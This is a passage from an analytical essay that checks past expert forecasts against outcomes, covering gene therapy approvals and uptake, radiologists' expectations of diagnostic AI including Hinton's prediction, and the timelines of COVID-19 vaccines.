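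Twenty diseases is also a low threshold, since geneticists know of several thousand disorders caused by a single gene. If "many" meant a tenth of them, the forecast was badly wrong, and we can't know how many respondents read it that way. Some may also have been thinking only of Japan, which approved its first gene therapy for an inherited disease in 2020, a ratio of 1.2. Still, an error of a few years either way is good for a forecast made 24 years ahead, in a field that then went through Gelsinger's death and the leukaemia cases, and it is much better than the same survey's dates for preventing metastasis or for an HIV vaccine.

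Under the criteria, an approval counts even if no one can get the treatment. Glybera was no longer available by 2019, so the number of diseases with an available approved gene therapy did not reach five until the end of 2020, when Europe licensed one for a fatal childhood brain disease. Doos and colleagues' collection includes a forecast of widespread gene therapy for familial hypercholesterolaemia, which does depend on use. American doctors first tried such a treatment in 1992, and no regulator has yet approved one.

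### Two institutions' forecasts from 2019

By 2019, forecasters could count gene therapy trials and estimate how many would succeed. Staff at the FDA and at a university research programme did this, but their forecasts are institutional projections, not surveys of experts.

In January 2019 Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA's commissioner, and Peter Marks, who ran its centre for biological medicines, predicted that by 2025 the agency would be approving 10 to 20 cell and gene therapies a year. BioProcess International's *Cell and gene therapies* (2019) reports that they based this on the products already in development, and that they expected companies to file more than 200 applications a year to start human trials. They also announced the hiring of 50 reviewers, which the forecast helped justify. The agency had approved 16 such products by then, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gene Therapy Drug Approval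 to Skyrocket by 2025, FDA Says* (2019).

The FDA's *2025 Biological License Application Approvals*, the official record for the target year, lists five cell and gene therapies, for an eye disease, a skin disease, growths in the airway, spinal muscular atrophy and an immune deficiency. A processed nerve graft could count as a sixth, but the agency leaves it off its own list of cell and gene products. The spinal muscular atrophy product, Itvisma, has the same active ingredient as Zolgensma, a gene therapy the agency approved in 2019. Depending on whether the graft and Itvisma are counted, the total is four, five or six, against a forecast of at least ten.

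A single year could be unlucky, so it is worth looking at the others. The 16 products of January 2019 had grown to 53 on the FDA's *Approved Cellular and Gene Therapy Products*, and the agency approved another in September 2026. Sorted by year of approval, the 38 additions look like this:

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
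| New cell and gene products | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 6 |

The highest annual total, nine in 2024, includes a cord-blood product, a kind of cell therapy that few people would have had in mind. The FDA initially rejected three of the products it approved in 2026, two over manufacturing questions and one over trial design. If it had approved all three on their first application, the 2025 total would have been seven.

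Gottlieb and Marks were right that approvals would speed up. The 16 earlier products had arrived since 2010, at fewer than two a year, and the FDA approved an average of seven a year from 2023 to 2025. Extending the old rate would have given a forecast about five a year too low for that period. The bottom of the official range, 10, was three too high, and the middle, 15, was eight too high, a larger error than extending the old rate would have produced. In January 2026 the FDA announced that it had approved close to 50 such therapies in the past decade. Its list then held 48 products, several of them licensed before 2016, so the FDA may also have been counting new uses of existing products.

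The other forecasts came from NEWDIGS, a drug development research programme then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Young (2019) projected approvals of CAR-T and TCR therapies, in which a laboratory adds a gene to immune cells so that they attack a cancer. The average forecast rose from 3 approvals in mid-2019 to 21.1 in 2024 and 50 in 2031. Only two such products were on sale in 2019, but one was approved for two cancers, so Young seems to have counted each use separately. By the end of 2024 the FDA had approved eight products for about 15 uses in total. The number of approved uses had therefore grown by about 12, compared with a forecast of 18, which is a moderate error. If the forecast is read as a number of products, it was more than twice the actual total.

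In *Estimating the Clinical Pipeline of Cell and Gene Therapies*, Quinn, Young and colleagues used the same programme's model to project 30 to 60 products and about 350,000 treated patients by 2030. Neither figure can be scored yet, but the product forecast will probably come true at its low end. Counting the September approval, the FDA has licensed 33 products that deliver genes or contain genetically modified cells, or fewer if those that patients must take repeatedly are excluded. The mix of products looks wrong, though. Quinn and colleagues expected about half of the launches to be for leukaemias and lymphomas of one type of white blood cell, but none of the five products approved in 2025 was for these cancers.

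The patient forecast looks less likely to come true. It requires an average of more than 30,000 patients a year from 2019 to 2030, and American hospitals are almost certainly treating far fewer. NEWDIGS acknowledges in *Cell and gene therapy (CGT) products and pipeline* that approvals have been slower than it first expected.

### What haematologists expected

Haemophilia and sickle cell disease are the best tests of adoption forecasts, because both have approved gene therapies and researchers have surveyed the doctors who would prescribe them. In haemophilia, the blood lacks a clotting protein, factor VIII in type A and factor IX in type B. In sickle cell disease, faulty haemoglobin bends red blood cells out of shape, and the misshapen cells block small vessels and cause attacks of severe pain.

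Haemophilia looked like an easy case because it involves one protein, doctors can measure that protein in a blood sample, and even a small rise reduces bleeding. *Ethical aspects of hemophilia gene therapy* describes "great expectations" from the beginning of the research. Vindeirinho's *Factor dosing increases, prophylaxis use highlight treatment changes* summarises a 2021 survey of 41 American specialists, in which 78% said they would recommend gene therapy to eligible patients at least a quarter of the time. Almost 40% already had patients in gene therapy trials, so this group knew the treatment better than most haematologists.

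Regulators approved the first haemophilia gene therapies in 2022. Three years later, Spherix Global Insights (2025), a market research firm, found that 86% of haematologists expected genetic therapies to change the field significantly, but few had prescribed one. The two surveys reached different doctors, so the comparison is rough, but sales figures support it. BioMarin's Roctavian, the first gene therapy for haemophilia A, cost $2.9 million a dose in the United States. Three Americans and two Italians received it in the second quarter of 2024, which pharmaphorum's *BioMarin keeps but scales down Roctavian gene therapy ops* called an improved quarter. Fierce Pharma's *BioMarin resigned to ending journey with hemophilia A gene therapy Roctavian* reported sales of $3 million for the third quarter of 2025, about the price of one dose.

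Companies have since abandoned two of the three haemophilia products that the FDA approved. Pfizer stopped selling Beqvez, for haemophilia B, in February 2025, less than a year after its approval. BioMarin (2026) announced in February that it was withdrawing Roctavian because it had found no qualified buyer, and said the decision was unrelated to efficacy or safety. Both remain on the FDA's list of approved products, so scoring forecasts against that list would count them as successes.

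Doctors have stronger reasons to use gene therapy in sickle cell disease, since existing drugs serve many patients badly. EMJ's *Gene Therapy Gaps in Sickle Cell Care* (2026) reports a survey of 138 Americans who treat children with the disease, of whom 86% were likely to refer eligible patients for gene therapy. Frangoul, Pipe and Hendry (2025), in *Gene Therapy in Hematology*, come closer to a forecast, using the records of 187 patients supplied by 109 haematologists. The doctors regarded only 12% of the patients as poor candidates and estimated that up to 29% might eventually receive gene therapy. Insurers had approved it for 1% (about two people), and another 6% had started to apply.

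By the end of September 2025, almost two years after regulators first approved Casgevy, the better-known of the two sickle cell products, fewer than fifty people worldwide had received it, including some with a different blood disorder, beta thalassaemia. The gap between 29% and 1% does not yet show that the doctors were wrong, because they gave no date for their forecast. They also gave no date for their estimate that as many as one in three haemophilia patients may ultimately have gene therapy.

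There are also reasons to think both estimates are too high. Frangoul helped run gene therapy trials in sickle cell disease, Pipe did so in haemophilia, and Hendry works for Spherix, which surveyed the doctors. "Up to" and "as many as" give only the top of a range. A third of Americans with haemophilia would be roughly 10,000 people, which seems very far off for a treatment with one product left on the American market.

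### Science, price and choice

The long delay before 2012 had mostly scientific causes. Researchers in 1990 knew which gene they wanted to deliver, but they had no vector that reached enough cells without provoking the immune system or disturbing other genes. More money from insurers would not have brought practical gene therapy forward by a decade. The errors after 2019 have more varied causes, and the haemophilia products show how easy it is to confuse them.

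Price and payment are the most obvious obstacles. BioMarin had trouble getting insurers to cover Roctavian, which kept interested patients from getting it, according to Hemophilia News Today's *Biomarin plans to sell rights to hemophilia A therapy Roctavian*. In Germany, the company agreed a national price with the authorities and then had to negotiate with individual insurers. It temporarily closed its factory and kept selling Roctavian in only three countries. For sickle cell disease, price matters less to patients than paperwork and hospital capacity. In a Spherix Global Insights survey, 82% of haematologists named institutional capacity as a limit on use. Patients need chemotherapy to destroy their old bone marrow and then weeks in a specialist hospital, and only some hospitals can provide this treatment.

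Poor sales also reduce the number of approvals. Late in 2024 Pfizer decided not to apply for a licence for a second haemophilia product, for type A, even though its final trial had reported results. The National Bleeding Disorders Foundation's *Authors discuss slow uptake of hemophilia gene therapies* reports that Pfizer blamed "weak demand" for dropping Beqvez. It also reports that a group of specialists objected to this explanation and pointed to doubts about long-term effects, the cost, and the shortage of centres able to give the treatment. The FDA's 2019 forecast relied on the share of trials that succeed, so it did not account for companies that give up after a successful trial.

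Eligibility rules limit how many patients can receive a gene therapy, whatever its price. *Barriers to gene therapy, understanding the concerns people with haemophilia have* (Fletcher, Jenner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the haemophilia trials excluded people with antibodies to clotting factor, serious liver damage, or existing immunity to the virus used as the vector. Several newer approvals are narrower still. The FDA licensed Kresladi in March 2026 only for children with a severe immune defect who have no matched sibling to donate bone marrow (FDA, *2026 Biological License Application Approvals*). Eligibility can also widen, and forecasters might miss that too. In July 2026 the FDA extended Casgevy, first approved for patients aged 12 and over, to children from the age of two.

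How long the effect lasts is a scientific question that trials of a year or two can't settle. In many people who received Roctavian, factor VIII levels rose at first and then declined year by year. Spherix Global Insights found doctors more interested in gene therapy for haemophilia B, where the effect seems to last longer and patients have fewer alternatives. A panel in 2015 could have correctly predicted that gene therapy for haemophilia A would work by 2025, but it would have been wrong to predict that the therapy would replace regular injections.

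Meanwhile the alternatives to gene therapy improved. Emicizumab, an antibody injected under the skin that does the job of factor VIII, reached the American market in 2017. In a survey summarised by Vindeirinho, more than 80% of specialists were prescribing it by 2021 even to patients for whom ordinary factor still worked. Frangoul and colleagues report that up to 45% of haematologists saw no need for gene therapy in haemophilia because existing products worked well enough. Pipe adds that patients fear a one-time treatment now would rule out a better one later. The fear is reasonable, since patients usually develop antibodies after one dose that block a second from the same kind of virus.

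Patients make the final decision, and surveys of doctors measure it poorly. *An analysis of attitudes toward gene therapy in people with severe hemophilia*, by Babayeva, Peyvandi and colleagues, found that 59% of its German participants would have rejected gene therapy at that time. About half of the participants got most of the knowledge questions right, so better information might change some minds. It seems unlikely to change enough to make the 78% figure for specialists' recommendations a good guide to how many patients will use the therapy.

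The safety questions of 1999 also remain. In November 2025 the FDA withdrew permission to use Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in patients who can no longer walk, and added its strongest warning about liver failure (CGTlive, *Therapy Status Board*, 2026). Novartis has also confirmed nine reported cases of tumours in patients treated with Zolgensma, another gene therapy (McKenzie, 2026). Doctors have given Zolgensma to several thousand children worldwide, and some children in a group that size will develop tumours for other reasons. If regulators conclude that the therapy's vector caused the reported tumours, doctors' 2025 forecasts of wide use could turn out too high for a reason unrelated to price or hospital capacity.

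## Diagnostic AI

Software that reads medical images faces fewer obstacles than gene therapy. It works on scans that hospitals already take, costs little per extra patient and needs no specialist ward, so hospitals could have adopted it soon after it became capable. Most of it uses deep learning, in which a program learns to recognise a disease from thousands of example images instead of following rules that a person wrote. The forecasts come mainly from radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, and from one computer scientist who thought the software would soon outperform them.

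The European Society of Radiology surveyed its members on AI in 2018, 2022 and 2024, so their expectations can be compared with what they later reported. Use of AI grew roughly as they had planned. Three-quarters had expected AI to increase or reduce their workload, but the effect has been small.

### What European radiologists expected

Codari, Melazzini and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of artificial intelligence on radiology*, describe the 2018 survey. The society emailed about 24,000 members, and 675 completed the questionnaire. The questions covered developments five to ten years ahead, so the forecasts can be checked between late 2023 and late 2028. Zanardo, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of AI on radiology*, sent 15 of the same questions to about 28,000 members in early 2024 and received 572 replies.

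| Answer | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI in clinical practice | 20% | 48% |
| Doesn't use it but plans to | 30% | 25% |
| AI will reduce reporting workload | 38% | 32% |
| AI will increase reporting workload | 37% | 47% |
| AI will not affect reporting workload | 25% | 21% |
| AI will increase the number of jobs | 32% | 20% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 23% | 28% |
| AI will not affect the number of jobs | 44% | 52% |

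The first two rows are consistent with a good forecast. If everyone with a plan in 2018 had carried it out and nobody else had started, 51% would have been using AI, and the figure for 2024 was 48%. The respondents gave no date for their plans, so we can't calculate a waiting-time ratio. Both surveys were anonymous, so nobody can check whether the 2018 respondents who planned to use AI were the ones using it in 2024.

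### The effect of a 2% response rate

Only 2.8% of the members replied in 2018 and 2.0% in 2024. Zanardo and colleagues give a margin of error of about four percentage points around 48%, but this covers only random sampling error. The members chose whether to answer a ten-minute questionnaire about AI, and those who already used AI probably had more reason to answer.

A small difference in willingness to reply can distort the result. Suppose 30% of members used AI in 2024, and 3.0% of users replied but only 1.5% of non-users. The overall response rate would still be about 2%, and the survey would show 46% using AI. The table gives the true shares that would produce the published figures if users were sometimes twice as likely to reply.

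| Users' likelihood of replying | True share, 2018 | True share, 2024 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as non-users in both years | 20% | 48% | 28 |
| Twice that of non-users in both years | 11% | 31% | 20 |
| Twice that of non-users in 2018 only | 11% | 48% | 37 |
| Twice that of non-users in 2024 only | 20% | 31% | 11 |

Use of AI rose in every case, so we can be fairly confident about the direction of the change but not its size. The close match between the 2018 plans and the use reported in 2024 could be a coincidence.

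The mix of respondents changed too. Qualified radiologists fell from 94% of respondents in 2018 to 61% in 2024, when another 15% were radiographers, who take the scans but don't usually interpret them. Radiographers may use different software and have different worries about jobs, which could explain some of the changes in the table. Zanardo and colleagues accept that their data probably don't reflect the views of the whole society.

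### Workload and jobs

The 2018 respondents who expected AI to change their workload split almost evenly on whether it would rise or fall. A large group would have been right either way, and a hospital could not have used the result to plan its staffing.

The society's 2022 survey asked about experience instead. *Current practical experience with artificial intelligence in clinical radiology* (Becker, Kotter and colleagues, 2022) reports 690 replies, a response rate of 2.5%. Of the 185 radiologists who had used AI to help with diagnosis, 23% said it had reduced their workload, 70% said it had not, and the rest skipped the question. Users rated algorithms that move urgent scans to the front of the queue a little better, with 23% finding them very helpful for reducing workload and 62% moderately helpful.

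Becker and colleagues compare this with the 2018 survey, in which 51% of the respondents who expected workload to change expected it to fall. Among all respondents, 38% expected it to fall, so the gap between expectation and experience is smaller than they suggest, though it remains. Their "no" answers also combine people whose workload stayed the same with people whose workload grew. They cite an analysis of published studies that separates the two, which found that AI reduced the workload in 4% of cases, left it unchanged in 46% and increased it in 48%.

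Better evidence comes from Britain, where the head of every radiology department answers an annual census. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, one in five departments reported that AI had reduced their workload. More than half used AI to help interpret images, and nearly three-quarters of those reported no effect on workload. In the society's 2018 survey, "no effect" was the least common forecast, and even fewer people chose it in the 2024 survey.

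AI may save more work in the tasks where hospitals use it least. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, only 11% of British departments use AI to draft reports, but 24% of those say it saves work, the highest share for any use. Image-reading tools can create work because a doctor must check what they flag. Moriarity, a Michigan radiologist and self-described AI optimist, told Issue Number One in *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) that he has to make more decisions every day because of AI.

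The forecasts about jobs are harder to score. The number of radiologists has grown since 2018 in Britain and the United States, so the 23% who expected AI to reduce it look wrong so far. But the question was about AI's effect, and the number could have grown for other reasons, so we can't say whether the 32% who expected more jobs or the 44% who expected no effect were closer. Respondents became more pessimistic between 2018 and 2024, while the job market was improving.

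### American plans to buy AI

The American College of Radiology ran a survey in April and May 2020 that asked about plans with dates, which are easier to score. Ridley reports in *What's keeping radiologists from adopting AI?* that 493 of the 1,861 respondents used AI. The published share is 33.5%, but 493 is 26.5% of 1,861, so the college probably left people who skipped the question out of the percentage. Becker and colleagues round the figure to about 30%. Of those not using AI, about 20% planned to buy it within one to five years, and 72% had no plans to.

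If everyone who planned to buy AI had done so by spring 2025 and nobody else had, between 41% and 47% of the respondents would have been using it. The closest later figure for the United States comes from AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*, which reports that about 47% of 215 surveyed members of the Society of Breast Imaging had adopted AI for detecting breast cancer. That is consistent with the plans, but breast imaging was already the most common area for AI image interpretation in 2020, so the share across all of radiology may well be lower.

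Ridley also notes that some breast specialists in the 2020 survey may have counted older computer-aided detection software as AI. If so, actual use in 2020 was lower than reported, and the profession had further to go by 2025 than its answers suggested.

Some radiologists don't decide whether their workplace buys AI software. In 2020, 31% of non-users said that they couldn't justify the expense or that the decision was not theirs. In the European survey of 2022, only 13% of respondents intended to acquire an AI tool, but the share using AI was eight points higher in the 2024 survey. Hospitals may have bought some of that software for doctors who had not planned to acquire any.

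### Why figures for current use disagree

Published figures for the share of radiologists using AI in the past few years range from about a quarter to more than 90%. Two sources add to the confusion. *Radiologists' perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in emergency radiology* (Centini, Fedorov and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2025) is based on 57 replies from about 5,000 people emailed at addresses collected from journal articles. Antonopoulos, writing for the Radiological Society of North America, reports on a network of 20 centres that had processed nearly 400,000 scans with AI since 2021.

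| Source | Period | Who | Response rate | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codari and colleagues | 2018 | European society's members | 2.8% | Uses AI in clinical practice | 20% |
| Ridley | 2020 | American radiologists | Not stated | Uses AI in clinical practice | 26.5% or 33.5% |
| Becker and colleagues | 2022 | European society's members | 2.5% | Has clinical experience with AI | 40% |
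| Zanardo and colleagues | 2024 | European society's members | 2.0% | Uses AI in clinical practice | 48% |
| Zanardo and colleagues | 2024 | Same people | 2.0% | Has ever used an AI tool | 74% |
| Centini and colleagues | 2024–25 | Radiologists who do emergency work | 1.1% | Uses AI daily in emergency imaging | 23% |
| Royal College of Radiologists | 2025 | British departments | 100% | Department uses AI for anything | 75% |
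| Royal College of Radiologists | 2025 | British departments | 100% | Department uses AI to help read scans | 58% |
| Antonopoulos | 2021–25 | Radiologists in one network | Not stated | Has used the network's AI tools | 91% |

Most of these figures are compatible. A department counts as using AI if one doctor in it does, so the share of departments must be higher than the share of doctors. Daily use is rarer than occasional use, and both are rarer than having tried a tool once. The two rows for Zanardo and colleagues come from the same 572 people, but the results differ by 26 percentage points because the questions were different.

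In the 2022 survey, 35 of the 50 Dutch respondents had clinical experience with AI, compared with 23 of the 71 Italians, so the European average also depends partly on how many people reply from each country.

The American Medical Association found in 2026 that 81% of physicians used AI, up from 38% in 2023, according to AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results*. The most common uses were summarising research and writing clinical notes, not diagnosis.

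The 58% figure for British departments is the table's best test of a forecast that radiologists would routinely use AI to interpret scans, because every department answered. But it only counts departments that have the software and doesn't measure how many of their scans go through it.

### Forecasts of change within ten years

*An international survey on AI in radiology* (Huisman, Ranschaert and colleagues, 2021) collected answers from 1,041 radiologists and trainees in 54 countries between April and July 2019. Most respondents (83%) were in Europe. Overall, 82% expected AI to change radiology within ten years, with 35% expecting a noticeable change within five years and 47% in five to ten.

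The five-year forecast fell due in mid-2024, and the ten-year forecast isn't due until 2029. The organisers did not define a noticeable change. By mid-2024 perhaps half of European radiologists were using AI, which would meet a loose definition. A stricter definition would require AI to have changed their workload or daily tasks, and for most of them it had not.

Respondents with advanced knowledge of AI had about five times the odds of expecting change within five years and about four times the odds of expecting AI to partly replace radiologists. This resembles Tichy's finding about self-rated experts, though nobody yet knows how wrong the optimists were. Almost half of all respondents expected partial replacement at some point, but only 1% or 3% expected full replacement (the paper gives both figures).

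Shihab Sarwar and colleagues reported in 2019 that about 80% of 487 pathologists expected AI to enter the pathology laboratory within ten years. The FDA authorised the first AI pathology product, which looks for prostate cancer in tissue samples, in 2021. If one authorised product counts as entering the laboratory, the forecast came true early, but most laboratories are still some way from routine use. General practitioners were more sceptical. Charlotte Blease and colleagues reported in 2018 that 68% of 720 general practitioners surveyed in Britain thought technology was unlikely ever to fully replace doctors in diagnosis. About half thought technology could fully replace doctors in predicting the course of a patient's illness, and half of those expected this within ten years.

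The most recent of these forecasts comes from emergency radiologists. Centini and colleagues found that 68% of their 57 respondents expected AI to be essential to emergency radiology within five years, although 39% had never used it for that work. The sample was small and nine in ten respondents worked in academic hospitals, so the result is weak evidence of what emergency radiologists in general expect.

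### Hinton's forecast about accuracy

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, made the best-known forecast about radiology at a conference in Toronto in late 2016. He said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. He added that it might take ten, according to a 2017 article by the data science podcast Data Skeptic, but later accounts often leave out the longer estimate.

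Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists was one researcher's opinion, not a survey, and he has since described it in different ways. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports him saying that he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he recalled predicting that radiologists would no longer be reading scans after about five years, a claim about what hospitals would do that he had not made so directly in 2016. Because these accounts differ, a scorer should use the words recorded at the time.

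The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would do the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training doctors, which requires different evidence.

Hinton's prediction about accuracy has no resolution criterion, so whether it came true depends on how many kinds of scan AI must read better than doctors. If one is enough, it came true early. In January 2020, a little over three years after he made the prediction, a team led by Google researchers reported that its system had outperformed all six radiologists in a test on 500 mammograms.

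Reading one kind of image for one disease is a small part of a radiologist's work. In 2025 Gans quoted the writer Deena Mousa's explanation that most radiology models look for a single finding, so a doctor would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a day's scans. This explanation became less convincing in September 2026, when *Science* published a test of DAMO RADAR, a model that looks for 146 conditions in 18 organs on abdominal CT scans. Alibaba's research institute and a hospital in Hangzhou led the work.

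The model and 26 radiologists from 14 institutions, 15 of them junior, each judged scans from 300 patients. On average, the model outperformed 23 of the radiologists, while three senior ones did slightly better than the model, according to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026). The comparison may have put the doctors at a disadvantage, because in ordinary work they also know the patient's symptoms, history and laboratory results.

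The researchers also tested the model on about 39,000 real examinations. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC averaged 0.913 across the 146 conditions. It fell only to about 0.895 at eight outside hospitals and was 0.904 for 17 conditions in emergency patients, as 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) reports. These results are the best evidence so far that Hinton was nearly right about accuracy, although the article's headline begins "Hinton was wrong!"

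Screening trials test AI in conditions closer to ordinary care. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with help from AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk, and most low-risk ones went to one radiologist instead of two. Radiologists in the AI group detected 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings. This is strong evidence that AI can reduce radiologists' work in programmes where two of them normally read every image, but it doesn't show that AI can work alone, because a radiologist still read every mammogram.

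The number of authorised products has also grown quickly. The FDA had cleared 56 AI algorithms for clinical use by July 2020, according to ActuIA, and about 873 for radiology alone by mid-2025, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI in Radiology*, a company blog post. These totals don't measure how many products succeeded. For most such products, the maker has to show the FDA that the device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale, but not that it is better than a doctor.

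| Reading of "do better than radiologists" | First met | Ratio against five years | Ratio against ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, in a reader study | January 2020 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Many conditions in one part of the body, in a reader study | September 2026 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| All the images a radiologist reads | Not yet | At least 2.0 | At least 1.0 |

Hinton offered five years as the obvious answer and ten as a possibility, so the five-year column is the fairer test. As most of his audience probably understood the forecast, its timeline was too short by at least a factor of two. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Hinton has said he was off by about a factor of three, which would move the date to about 2031.

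### Hinton's advice about jobs

Enough time has passed to judge how the advice to stop training radiologists would have worked out for people who followed it. In the United States, radiology training after medical school takes five or six years, so a doctor who started in 2017 finished in 2022 or 2023, when hospitals were short of radiologists.

*A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. In March 2026 about 4,333 posts were advertised, and posts took an average of 130 days to fill. The average salary in 2025 was $571,000. Gans reports that residency programmes offered a record 1,208 diagnostic radiology places in 2025. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, which has adopted AI enthusiastically, has increased its radiology staff by 55% since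 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

Hinton's forecast was about radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, but some of the evidence people cite against it is about the technologists who operate the scanners. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, points to a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. That shortage does suggest that demand for scans is high.

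One of the two reasons Hinton now gives for his mistake is that he knew too little about the job. His picture of a radiologist came from a former student, a doctor who disliked dealing with people and spent all his time reading scans. John Mongan, a radiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, says in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* that the forecasters understood computer vision but not radiology. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis, according to Gans. They spend the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching, and some also carry out procedures.

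Hinton's other reason is that if AI makes reading a scan cheaper, doctors will order more scans, so radiologists' work won't fall. This may become important, but it probably explains little of what has happened so far. American radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, when most users of AI said it had not reduced their workload. Ageing patients and wider insurance coverage are more likely causes of the rise. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists also blames new clinical guidelines that call for more imaging.

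Payment rules also protect radiologists' jobs. Medicare pays for a scan's interpretation only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and nobody has settled who would be liable if AI working alone missed a cancer. A model that beat every radiologist in a reader study would not change the payment rule or settle the liability question.

The accuracy of DAMO RADAR matters more for jobs if the tool also makes doctors faster. In the *Science* study, AI assistance cut the average reading time by 30.7% and raised the doctors' sensitivity, the share of real disease they found, by about 10%. In the 20-centre network that Antonopoulos describes, AI cut the time taken to return results by 16% for knee MRI and 33% for X-rays of injuries. Results may come back sooner because a scan was moved up the queue, even if the radiologist spent just as long on it. Xiao Wenbo, who heads radiology at the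 Hangzhou hospital, worries about what junior doctors learn. With AI they can write reports close to a senior doctor's standard, but without it they return to their own level.

Forecasts of a radiologist shortage have also been inaccurate. The Royal College of Radiologists once forecast that, without more training and better retention, Britain would have 44% fewer consultant radiologists than it needed by 2025, a gap of 3,613, according to Clinical Services Journal's *NHS needs thousands more radiologists to keep patients safe*. The college's 2025 census put the shortfall at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts. The college has changed its method of calculation, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. It also campaigns for more training places, which gives it a reason to stress shortages. It now forecasts a 40% shortfall by 2030. That forecast extrapolates recent growth in complex scans and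 in the workforce, and it would be too high if AI began to save radiologists as much time in ordinary hospitals as it did in the *Science* study.

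## COVID-19 vaccines and cancer trials

Forecasts of COVID-19 vaccines and of clinical trials are easier to score than radiologists' expectations of AI, because experts gave dates or probabilities that could be checked against a regulator's decision or a trial result within months or a few years. Vaccine experts expected the first COVID-19 vaccines to take longer than they did. Doctors running ordinary trials were far too confident that their own trials would finish on time.

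### What vaccine experts expected in June 2020

*Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 28 vaccine specialists in late June 2020. They had worked on vaccines for a median of 25 years, and 20 of them were based in Canada. Each gave a best guess, a soonest date and a latest date for three events. McGill University's own account, *Expert opinion* in the McGill Reporter, gives the average answers. The ratios in the table compare the actual wait with the best-guess wait, both counted from 28 June.

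| Event | Soonest | Best guess | Latest | What happened | Waiting-time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trial with at least 5,000 people reports results | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | 9 November 2020 | 0.5 |
| People at highest risk can get a vaccine in the US or Canada | February 2021 | March/April 2021 | December 2021 | 14 December 2020 | 0.6 |
| The general public can get one | June 2021 | September/October 2021 | July 2022 | 19 April 2021 | 0.6 |

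All three events happened before the average "soonest" date, though the trial date depends a little on what counts as reporting results. Pfizer and BioNTech announced on 9 November that their vaccine was more than 90% effective, but they published the full results on 10 December, which would match the soonest date. Every American state had opened vaccination to all adults by 19 April. Many people still waited some weeks for an appointment, though most who wanted one had it before June.

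The published questions don't define "soonest" as a probability. If the experts meant a date with only a 10% chance of being too late, it was too late in all three cases. This is weaker evidence against the forecasts than three independent misses would be, because one successful trial brought all three dates forward.

The median expert also gave a 40% chance that the first large trial in the United States or Canada would fail to show that its vaccine worked, and a 30% chance that the FDA would give the first widely used vaccine a boxed warning, its most serious kind. Pfizer's trial reported first and succeeded. The FDA later added a warning about heart inflammation to the vaccine's label, but not a boxed one. *COVID coverup* (Thacker, October 2026) accused the FDA of hiding the vaccine's risks to children and complained that it had not acted on a recommendation for a warning. This partisan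 article is poor evidence about safety, but a writer so hostile to the FDA would hardly have overlooked a boxed warning.

The median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.13 if both outcomes are scored as no. Two questions are too few to show skill, and the 40% forecast may be little more than a base rate. According to *Development of vaccines for SARS-CoV-2*, 42% of products that reach large final-stage trials fail there.

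### A model built on interviews

McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues (2020) interviewed 16 of the 80 experts they contacted for *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions*, a paper for the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington. They asked how likely a vaccine was to pass each stage of testing and how long each stage would take. They showed the experts historical figures first, because people tend to give better estimates when they have a number to adjust. A computer model then simulated more than 200 vaccine candidates 30,000 times and counted how often at least one had been approved by a given date.

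McDonnell and colleagues' model gave a 1.7% chance of an approval in 2020, 50% by the end of April 2021 and 85% by the end of 2021. They counted conditional approval by a strict regulator, but not emergency authorisation. The European Union gave Pfizer's vaccine conditional approval on 21 December 2020, so an approval came in 2020 despite the 1.7% forecast. The waiting-time ratio for the 50% date is 0.45, counting from 7 September, when the team last asked its experts for updates. The FDA granted a full American licence on 23 August 2021. If only that counted, the ratio would be 1.5 and the model would look too optimistic.

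The model gave approval in 2020 a low probability because of its inputs. The experts thought a final-stage trial would most likely take nine months and regulatory review another three. For the fastest case, the model used the 20th percentile of their estimates, three months for the trial and one for the review. It apparently treated these as limits, which would have excluded the experts' fastest estimates. Pfizer's final-stage trial began on 27 July and reported after three and a half months, and European approval came six weeks later. Each step took about two weeks longer than the model's fastest case. Even with more optimistic inputs, the model did not make approval more likely than not until January 2021.

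When the institute published the forecast in October, outsiders had better information than the experts' general estimates. Pfizer's chief executive had said in September that he expected to know by the end of October whether the vaccine worked. McDonnell and colleagues distrusted company statements like this because companies have strong incentives to show progress. Such distrust is usually sensible, but his estimate was off by only about ten days.

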